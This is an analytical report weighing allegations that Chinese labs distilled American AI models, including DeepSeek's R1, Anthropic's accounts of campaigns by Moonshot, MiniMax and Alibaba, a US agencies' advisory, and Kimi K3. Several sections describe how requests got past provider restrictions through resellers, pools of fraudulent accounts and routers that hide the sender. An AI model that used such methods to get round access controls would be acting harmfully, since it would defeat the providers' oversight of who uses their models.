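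OpenAI and Microsoft had more direct evidence. Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. Both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. The timing fits, since DeepSeek was preparing V3 and R1 in late 2024. But the reports don't establish what the account holders asked for, or whether DeepSeek used any of the data to train R1.

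In a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had found new ways past its defences, reaching its models through unauthorised resellers and through third-party routers that conceal who sent a request. These allegations mainly concern the year after R1's release and the training of its successor. Just Security concluded from this and other disclosures in February 2026 that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but evidence of copying in 2025 does not establish how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024.

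In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broader accusation that DeepSeek had run an organised distillation campaign since late 2024 to train R1 and V3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They listed twelve models that DeepSeek had allegedly used as teachers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT and one of xAI's Grok.

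Eight of the twelve models on the list came out after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so they are too recent for DeepSeek to have trained the original R1 or V3 on their outputs. The Claude models came out between 24 February (Claude 3.7) and 29 September (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Google released the first preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, xAI released Grok 4 in July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The other four models are variants of GPT-4, and o1 is not on the list.

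The agencies may have meant later versions with the same names. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and further versions of V3 later that year. The developer Sam Paech found that the updated R1's wording resembled that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. This would fit the agencies' list, although similar wording is weak evidence of where training data came from. The agencies' accusation may well be correct for those later versions, but it adds little to the case that DeepSeek copied o1.

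### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek told referees during *Nature*'s peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

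The denial covers only reasoning examples. It leaves open whether answers from OpenAI's models were in V3's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders can't check. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticises the *Nature* paper for this lack of openness.

DeepSeek and the five other companies that the agencies named in the September 2026 advisory did not respond to a request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

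### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's low costs caused as much alarm as R1's scores. Technology shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, partly because investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for $5.6 million. That figure is for V3. It comes from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and DeepSeek stated when it published the figure that it left out earlier research and test runs. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek added the cost of turning V3-Base into R1:

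| Step | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The training runs that DeepSeek counted for V3 and R1 therefore cost about $5.9 million in chip time. Building a company that can carry out such runs costs much more. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek can use the same chips for many experiments and models.

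The US agencies also called the $5.6 million misleading because it omitted the true cost of the data DeepSeek had allegedly obtained by distillation. Buying such data would have added little to the total. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning samples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in all. At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, that much text would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of the $5.6 million. The agencies may instead have meant what American companies spent developing the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled. That sum would be far larger, but it would count towards R1's cost only to the extent that DeepSeek relied on those models' outputs.

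R1 probably took much less computing power to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train R1, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If the guess is right, copying might explain part of the difference, but so might V3's efficient design.

### Rediscovery with a hint from OpenAI

The evidence that DeepSeek worked out its training method for itself is fairly strong. It had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, before o1 existed. It described its method in enough detail for others to try, and outsiders found that reinforcement learning improved other models' reasoning too. But DeepSeek also had a hint from OpenAI, which disclosed when it announced o1-preview that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. Rivals then knew which of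 many possible approaches to devote computing power to.

Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. A company can't prevent this kind of leakage by closing suspicious accounts or hiding reasoning traces, because rivals can learn what to try from the announcement alone.

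How much DeepSeek gained by copying is uncertain. V3-Base learned from some text from OpenAI's models that was already on the web, and people connected to DeepSeek may have collected more through OpenAI's API in late 2024. Such text could have made V3 a better starting point or saved DeepSeek time in fine-tuning. The successful replications make it less likely that R1 needed o1's reasoning, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek used some. Settling the question would require DeepSeek's fine-tuning data or OpenAI's records of what the suspected accounts received.

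## What is known about the distillation campaigns reported in 2026?

In 2026 American developers made far more detailed accusations than OpenAI and Microsoft had made about R1. Anthropic counted the requests that it attributed to four Chinese companies, and three US agencies listed the American models that six companies had allegedly used as teachers. Outsiders can't inspect the records behind these claims, but Chinese researchers have also described in public papers how they trained on American models' answers.

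### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

DeepSeek wanted examples of reasoning on many kinds of task. It had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which yields rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. The accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers through the technical metadata sent with their requests.

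DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is small compared with the 800,000 samples it used to fine-tune R1, and some of the exchanges presumably returned only a grade. DeepSeek evidently thought this grading was worth trying despite its cost, though perhaps not on a large scale.

Moonshot concentrated on agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out a task in many steps, using other software. It also sought skills in coding, data analysis, interpreting images and operating a computer. Later in the campaign, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic matched metadata from the campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

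MiniMax's campaign targeted Claude's abilities in agentic coding and coordinating several tools. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and the infrastructure used, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could watch how MiniMax reacted to a new Claude release. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the move is weak evidence of distillation, but it suggests that MiniMax was following Claude's releases closely and could redirect much of a large operation in a day.

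### What Anthropic could and could not see

Anthropic has records of the requests and Claude's answers, but it had to infer who sent the requests. It expressed high confidence in its conclusions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A match between the metadata and named employees is fairly strong evidence if the metadata is as specific as Anthropic suggests, but Anthropic did not publish the metadata.

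Anthropic couldn't observe the companies' training, so it also had to infer what they did with the answers from the pattern of the prompts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. A single customer might send such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Training is the most likely purpose of such repetition, although a developer might also send many similar prompts to compare Claude with its own model.

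The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model could have learned. An agent may call a model dozens of times during one programming task, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could represent far fewer finished tasks. Distillers also discard many answers. Anthropic concluded that the rapid advances of these Chinese companies depended "in significant part" on American models, but the counts alone can't establish this dependence. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it used its conclusion to defend them against the argument that Chinese progress shows they don't work. Toner told the Senate that the evidence of distillation was strong, but that public information did not show how much distillation had helped.

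No court has tested Anthropic's evidence against the companies it accused. American developers have lobbied the government instead of suing, which a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) was because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. SCSP, a Washington research group that favours stronger action against distillers, describes the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

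### How the requests reached Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It found that developers got around this by buying access from resellers. The resellers spread their customers' requests over large pools of fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies that offer Claude, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. US agencies call such resellers "transfer stations". The agencies also accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

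One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three companies therefore may not have opened all 24,000 accounts themselves. Anthropic also had to separate the distillers' requests from everyone else's, and its totals are only as accurate as that sorting. People in China who just want to use Claude have to evade the same restrictions, and as SCSP points out, buying from a transfer station doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

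### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That many exchanges would exceed the combined total of the three companies named in February.

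These figures work out to 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A programmer using Claude for ordinary work could easily send that many, which helps explain why a provider can't rely on per-account limits and has to look for coordination between accounts.

The operators mainly sought skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Neither The Next Web nor Freifeld describes how Anthropic connected the operators to Alibaba. In February, Anthropic said it had used metadata to identify particular employees of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The link to Alibaba is therefore harder to assess, even though the alleged campaign was much larger.

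Anthropic also told the senators that the campaign had defied a White House warning. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He sent the memo on 23 April, a day after the campaign began by Anthropic's dates. The operators therefore can't have started in defiance of it, but they continued for six weeks afterwards.

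Anthropic had commercial reasons to press the case. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap imitations of Claude could take customers from it. Its letter asked for penalties on distillers and for clearer antitrust guidance that would let American developers share more information about them. Alibaba had no comment.

### Reports from Google and OpenAI

In February, Google also reported attempts to copy its models. One sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is fewer than Anthropic attributed to any of the four companies, and the number of queries doesn't show whether anyone succeeded in training a model on the answers.

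OpenAI's memo to Congress that month focused on DeepSeek. In it, OpenAI said that most of the hostile activity it had seen came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, as Caixin Global reports. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek thus face accusations from two competing American companies, each with its own records. The accusations are therefore less likely to result from a simple mistake by one company, although both accusers would benefit from stricter rules against their Chinese competitors.

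### The agencies' advisory of 8 September

The US government made its most detailed accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also advised American developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers. DeepSeek's entry includes several models that came out too late to have helped train the original R1. The agencies made these claims about the other five:

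| Company | Period | Alleged teachers | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | Software engineering, mathematics, data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude models, the coding tool Claude Code and three Gemini models | Reasoning traces and software engineering for its M2 model |
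| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Moonshot's entry includes the claim that the company trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Alibaba's entry covers a different period from Anthropic's letter, so it doesn't confirm the letter's figure of 28.8 million exchanges.

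The agencies listed these models without showing how they connected each one to a company. They may have intelligence that they can't publish, but they also drew on what American companies had already disclosed. According to SecureWorld, the advisory repeats the finding that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and it cites industry reports of large account networks. The agencies endorse the Anthropic findings they repeat, but they add no independent evidence that outsiders can examine.

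Some entries also stretch the meaning of unauthorised distillation. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose permissive licence lets anyone train on its answers. The agencies accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code to write and check its own software, which would break Anthropic's access rules but isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained a model on the results. Moonshot's list also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, the second time under Google's nickname for it, Nano Banana.

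MiniMax's list of alleged teachers has the same problem with dates as DeepSeek's. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released three weeks after MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, so it could have contributed only to later versions of M2. These errors and ambiguities don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as exact records of how each model was trained.

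The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. However, the amount of text a company collects doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from that text. An investigator would also need to know what else the company trained on and how well the model performed without the American answers.

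### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The advisory alleges that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred this and present no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. The Next Web also distinguishes awareness from direction and notes that the agencies qualified even the claim of awareness with "likely".

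Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the allegations after February 2026, when American companies made them in public. The claim that officials knew matters more for the earlier period, from late 2024, but the agencies have published nothing that shows what officials knew then.

Chinese policy documents provide some indirect evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and outlets including AsiaOne published the results in November (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy. For example, a manufacturing policy package issued by eight agencies in January 2026 includes support for it. But the documents don't instruct companies to distil American models, and a factory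 could follow the policy by distilling an open-weight Chinese model.

### China's replies

The accused companies have said little in public about the 2026 allegations, and most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. The foreign ministry rejected the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry responded at greater length, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly on computing power and data. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

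The ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts. It also accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies have said they distil Chinese models. This comparison does not account for permission. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that allow others to build on them, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

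Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. They told US Commerce Department officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

### Distillation in published Chinese research

Reuters also found Chinese researchers openly describing their use of American models. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team translated them with GPT-4o mini and produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which it used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. At least one Chinese team was therefore training on o1's answers while DeepSeek was preparing R1, but this is not evidence that DeepSeek did the same. The researchers warned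 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then training a smaller model on those plans to organise such teams.

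A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Reuters also found that companies now sell or use software that automates distillation, and that specialist workers prepare the material.

These papers are the best public evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because they describe the method and name the models. Alibaba's paper is especially relevant because it shows that the company has used an American competitor's answers to improve Qwen. But the papers concern OpenAI's models and do not mention the Claude campaign Anthropic alleges. Their scale may also be very different. The 10,750 examples from Shanghai are less than a thousandth of MiniMax's reported exchanges.

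Such work may have been prohibited even if it was published openly. Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models, and that companies largely accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Alibaba sells access to Qwen in competition with OpenAI, so its researchers would be more likely than academics to have broken OpenAI's terms, unless one of the exceptions in those terms applied.

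### American developers distil one another too

The clearest admission by an American developer came from Elon Musk during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt asked whether that meant yes, Musk replied, "Partly." He added that it was standard practice for companies to use other AI systems to validate their own.

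Musk's admission is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation because he made it while testifying in court and it did his company no good. But "partly" doesn't specify which models xAI trained this way, how much of OpenAI's output it used or whether the practice made much difference. His claim about the rest of the industry is weaker, because he had a motive to present xAI's conduct as normal and named no other company in that exchange. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* notes that people in the industry had long assumed that American laboratories distil one another's models, and that the testimony confirmed it in at least one case. The testimony does not establish that OpenAI trains on its competitors' outputs.

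Other American companies have defended distillation as a method without admitting that they distil rivals' models. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Caixin Global reports that they called distillation an essential technique for evaluating and improving models, and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial rules. Microsoft signed even though its own security researchers had reportedly raised the alarm about DeepSeek in late 2024. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds, and Meta and Hugging Face distribute open-weight models, so the signatories also had commercial reasons to oppose broad restrictions.

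The American and Chinese cases differ most in how the distillers got access. An American company such as xAI can open an OpenAI account under its own name, even if it then breaks the terms of use. A Chinese developer that distils Claude also has to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions, which is why Anthropic puts so much emphasis on fraudulent accounts in its accusations.

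## Was Kimi K3 copied from Claude Fable 5?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored within a few points of the best American models on a widely used index. Six days later a White House official accused the company of building it using the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only on 9 June. The accusation combines three claims that need different evidence: that Moonshot queried Fable 5, that it trained K3 on the answers, and that those answers explain why K3 is so good.

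### How close K3 came

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and became the largest open-weight model when Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The next open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1 (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). In blind tests on the website Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see) (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027 (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026).

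In daily use the gap seems to have been wider. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot's own warning of a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, tried K3 on his own programming work. In his podcast with Lambert, *Open models recap*, he said its code was simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but missed unusual cases that they caught. He put K3 roughly level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 on such work.

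British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

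These results are preliminary. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking from those models than the scores suggest.

### The accusation and the replies

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had developed "a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation" against American models (Quartz, 2026), and said that it had targeted Fable 5. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the treasury secretary, the trade representative and a State Department official made similar claims of theft that week, and that the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA repeated the claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Fable 5.

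Moonshot denied the accusation of distillation. China's commerce ministry also rejected it and defended distillation as a widespread practice. This was the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry repeated its position in September.

Several AI researchers objected that officials had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). On the day of Kratsios's post, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. Ten weeks later, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

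### Did Moonshot query Fable 5?

Moonshot probably obtained at least some of Fable 5's answers. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models to Moonshot and traced some of them to the company's senior staff. Moonshot had put so much effort into gaining access to those models that it would have had a strong reason to try Fable 5 too.

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, also includes test results for Fable 5. The post compared how well several models could speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Each model had up to 24 hours to work on four tasks. Moonshot wrote that a third party had evaluated Fable 5 and that the results might include "fallback behavior", which probably means that another model answered some of the requests. Testing a competitor is normal, so the post doesn't support the charge of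 a secret distillation campaign.

Kratsios's claim about an internal platform is more specific. Anthropic could see requests arriving from many accounts, but not the software Moonshot's employees used to send them. Officials must have learned of the platform from someone with inside knowledge or from intelligence, or inferred it from the pattern of requests. They have not disclosed which, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the claim is.

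### Could the answers have reached K3 in time?

The AI researchers Braden Hancock and Nathan Lambert argue that Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered much to K3. The dates support their view but don't rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June under US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The table shows how many exchanges a distiller could have collected at 640,000 a day, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for the alleged Alibaba campaign.

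| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Exchanges at 640,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Available | 1.9 million |
| 12 June–1 July | Withdrawn | None |
| 1–16 July, until K3's announcement | Available | 9.6 million |
| 16–27 July, until the release of K3's weights | Available | 7.0 million |

Three days in June would thus have been enough to gather a large fine-tuning set, if Moonshot had its prompts and accounts ready. Moonshot could also have afforded it. A million answers as long as DeepSeek's samples for R1 would total 5.4 billion tokens and cost $270,000 at Fable 5's list price, and Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May.

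By 15 June a hobbyist, lordx64, had put a model called *Qwable-v1* (lordx64, 2026) online, and its listing names a set of Fable 5 outputs among its training data. It was built on a small Qwen model that had already learned from an earlier Claude model. K3 has 80 times as many parameters, so the example shows only that people could collect Fable 5's answers and train a model on them within a week.

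Using the data would have been harder for Moonshot than collecting it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3. If Moonshot collected its data in June and followed the usual order, with fine-tuning before most of the reinforcement learning, it had 34 days to filter the data, complete both stages, test the model and launch it. If it started in July, it had 15 days.

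Moonshot could have moved faster by adding Fable 5's answers late, perhaps to improve one skill in a nearly finished model. Even a small set of answers might have helped, as it did with Stanford's s1, although K3 could already reason at length, so it had less to gain. Moonshot planned to add modes with less reasoning after the launch, so it may have continued training K3 after 16 July. The agencies' claim could be true of a later version even if Fable 5 contributed nothing to the first.

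K3's habit of calling itself Claude doesn't show when its training data was produced. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), a personal blog post, puts the frequency at 15%. An earlier Kimi chatbot also introduced itself as Claude, as China-US Focus describes, and it could not have learned this from Fable 5. The habit could come from older Claude models or from web pages, as with DeepSeek's V3, which called itself ChatGPT.

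Public evidence therefore supports at most a small contribution from Fable 5. Moonshot had time to collect its answers and probably to do some training on them, but very little time to build K3 around them.

### Could Fable 5 have graded K3's practice?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposed another way Fable 5 might have helped. He argued that distillation becomes more valuable as developers do more reinforcement learning, because the teacher model can grade the student model's attempts. Moonshot would not have needed to finish this grading before reinforcement learning began.

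Lambert's objection to the cost of such grading applies here too. Lambert and Brand add that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that waiting for a top model to grade them would slow the run down. A developer does better with a smaller grader running close to its own chips.

The scale of K3's training supports their objection. Moonshot trained K3 to carry out long tasks in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run programs safely. If Fable 5 had graded one attempt from each sandbox, at 640,000 attempts a day, grading would have taken about 80 days. Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before K3's announcement, enough time to grade less than a quarter of the attempts. Moonshot could have used it for a small set of difficult tasks, but most of the rewards must have come from elsewhere.

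### What Moonshot says made K3 better

Moonshot credits K3's abilities to its design, size and reinforcement learning. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that changes to the design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into better performance. This is the company's own estimate, but some of the changes are easy to inspect because Moonshot published the weights and much of the code.

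One change concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. In standard attention, each unit stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read. If each list has 128 numbers, a text of a million tokens requires 256 million numbers per unit. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a single 128-by-128 table and updates it as the model reads. The table holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. It saves a great deal of memory but can't preserve every detail, so Moonshot combined 69 layers of this kind with 24 that still keep a compressed record of each token, as described in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

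K3 also saves computation by selecting only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore active at once. Another change lets later layers draw selectively on the results of earlier ones.

Moonshot could not have copied these features from Fable 5's answers. It had also used an earlier form of its attention method in Kimi Linear, a model it released in October 2025, eight months before Fable 5.

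After the initial fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions of K3 for different fields and levels of reasoning effort, according to study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*. It then combined their skills in one model through "multi-teacher on-policy distillation". In the usual form of this method, the student writes an answer and a teacher rates each token in it. Training makes this quantity small on average:

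L = Σ_t [log P_student(token t) − log P_teacher(token t)]

L falls when the student generates text that the teacher also gives a high probability. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%. That token adds log(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, to the sum, so training lowers the student's probability for it.

This stage is distillation, but the teachers were Moonshot's own specialist models. The method also requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which Moonshot could compute for its specialists but not for Claude. Fable 5 is therefore very unlikely to have been a teacher at this stage.

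### Do the answers explain K3's level?

The claim that Fable 5's answers explain K3's capability has the weakest support. For it to be true, Moonshot must have trained on many of those answers and gained more from them than from its own work. The dates leave little time for this, and K3's technical report describes much that Fable 5 could not have supplied.

K3's weakness at hacking has led some observers to suspect copying. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that this gap and a similar one in mathematics could be signs of distillation. Fable 5's safeguards would have made it hard to collect examples of hacking. However, a company that copied nothing would have the same gap if it put little effort into training its model to hack. The test results are therefore weak evidence about how Moonshot trained K3, though they show that K3 is far from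 a full copy of the leading American models.

Lambert and Brand credit reinforcement learning with most of a model's advanced abilities. They argue that if training on stronger models' answers were enough to produce those abilities, any developer could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, which they don't expect. One rough comparison is Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines released the day before K3. Some of its first fine-tuning data came from an earlier Kimi model, and Lambert described its scores as decent but short of the frontier. Inkling differed from K3 in many other ways, so the comparison is only an illustration.

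Older Claude models may have contributed a good deal to K3 even if Fable 5 contributed almost nothing. According to the US agencies, Moonshot had been distilling American models since at least mid-2025, which would have given it time to use their answers throughout K3's development. Lambert estimates that samples from a leading model can save a follower a few months in a specialised field.

### The servers in Thailand

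Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia Blackwell servers in Thailand to build K3. US export controls keep these servers from Chinese developers. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* describes this as an accusation of breaking the controls, separate from the charge of distillation.

K3 certainly needed a lot of computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 took about 2.8 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek's V3. K3's better design may have reduced the number of tokens it needed, but Moonshot also needed computing power for reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand both believed that Chinese developers' use of restricted chips had grown sharply over the previous six to nine months. They included both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies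 use in other countries, but gave no figures. Their impression makes Kratsios's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm that Moonshot had servers in Thailand.

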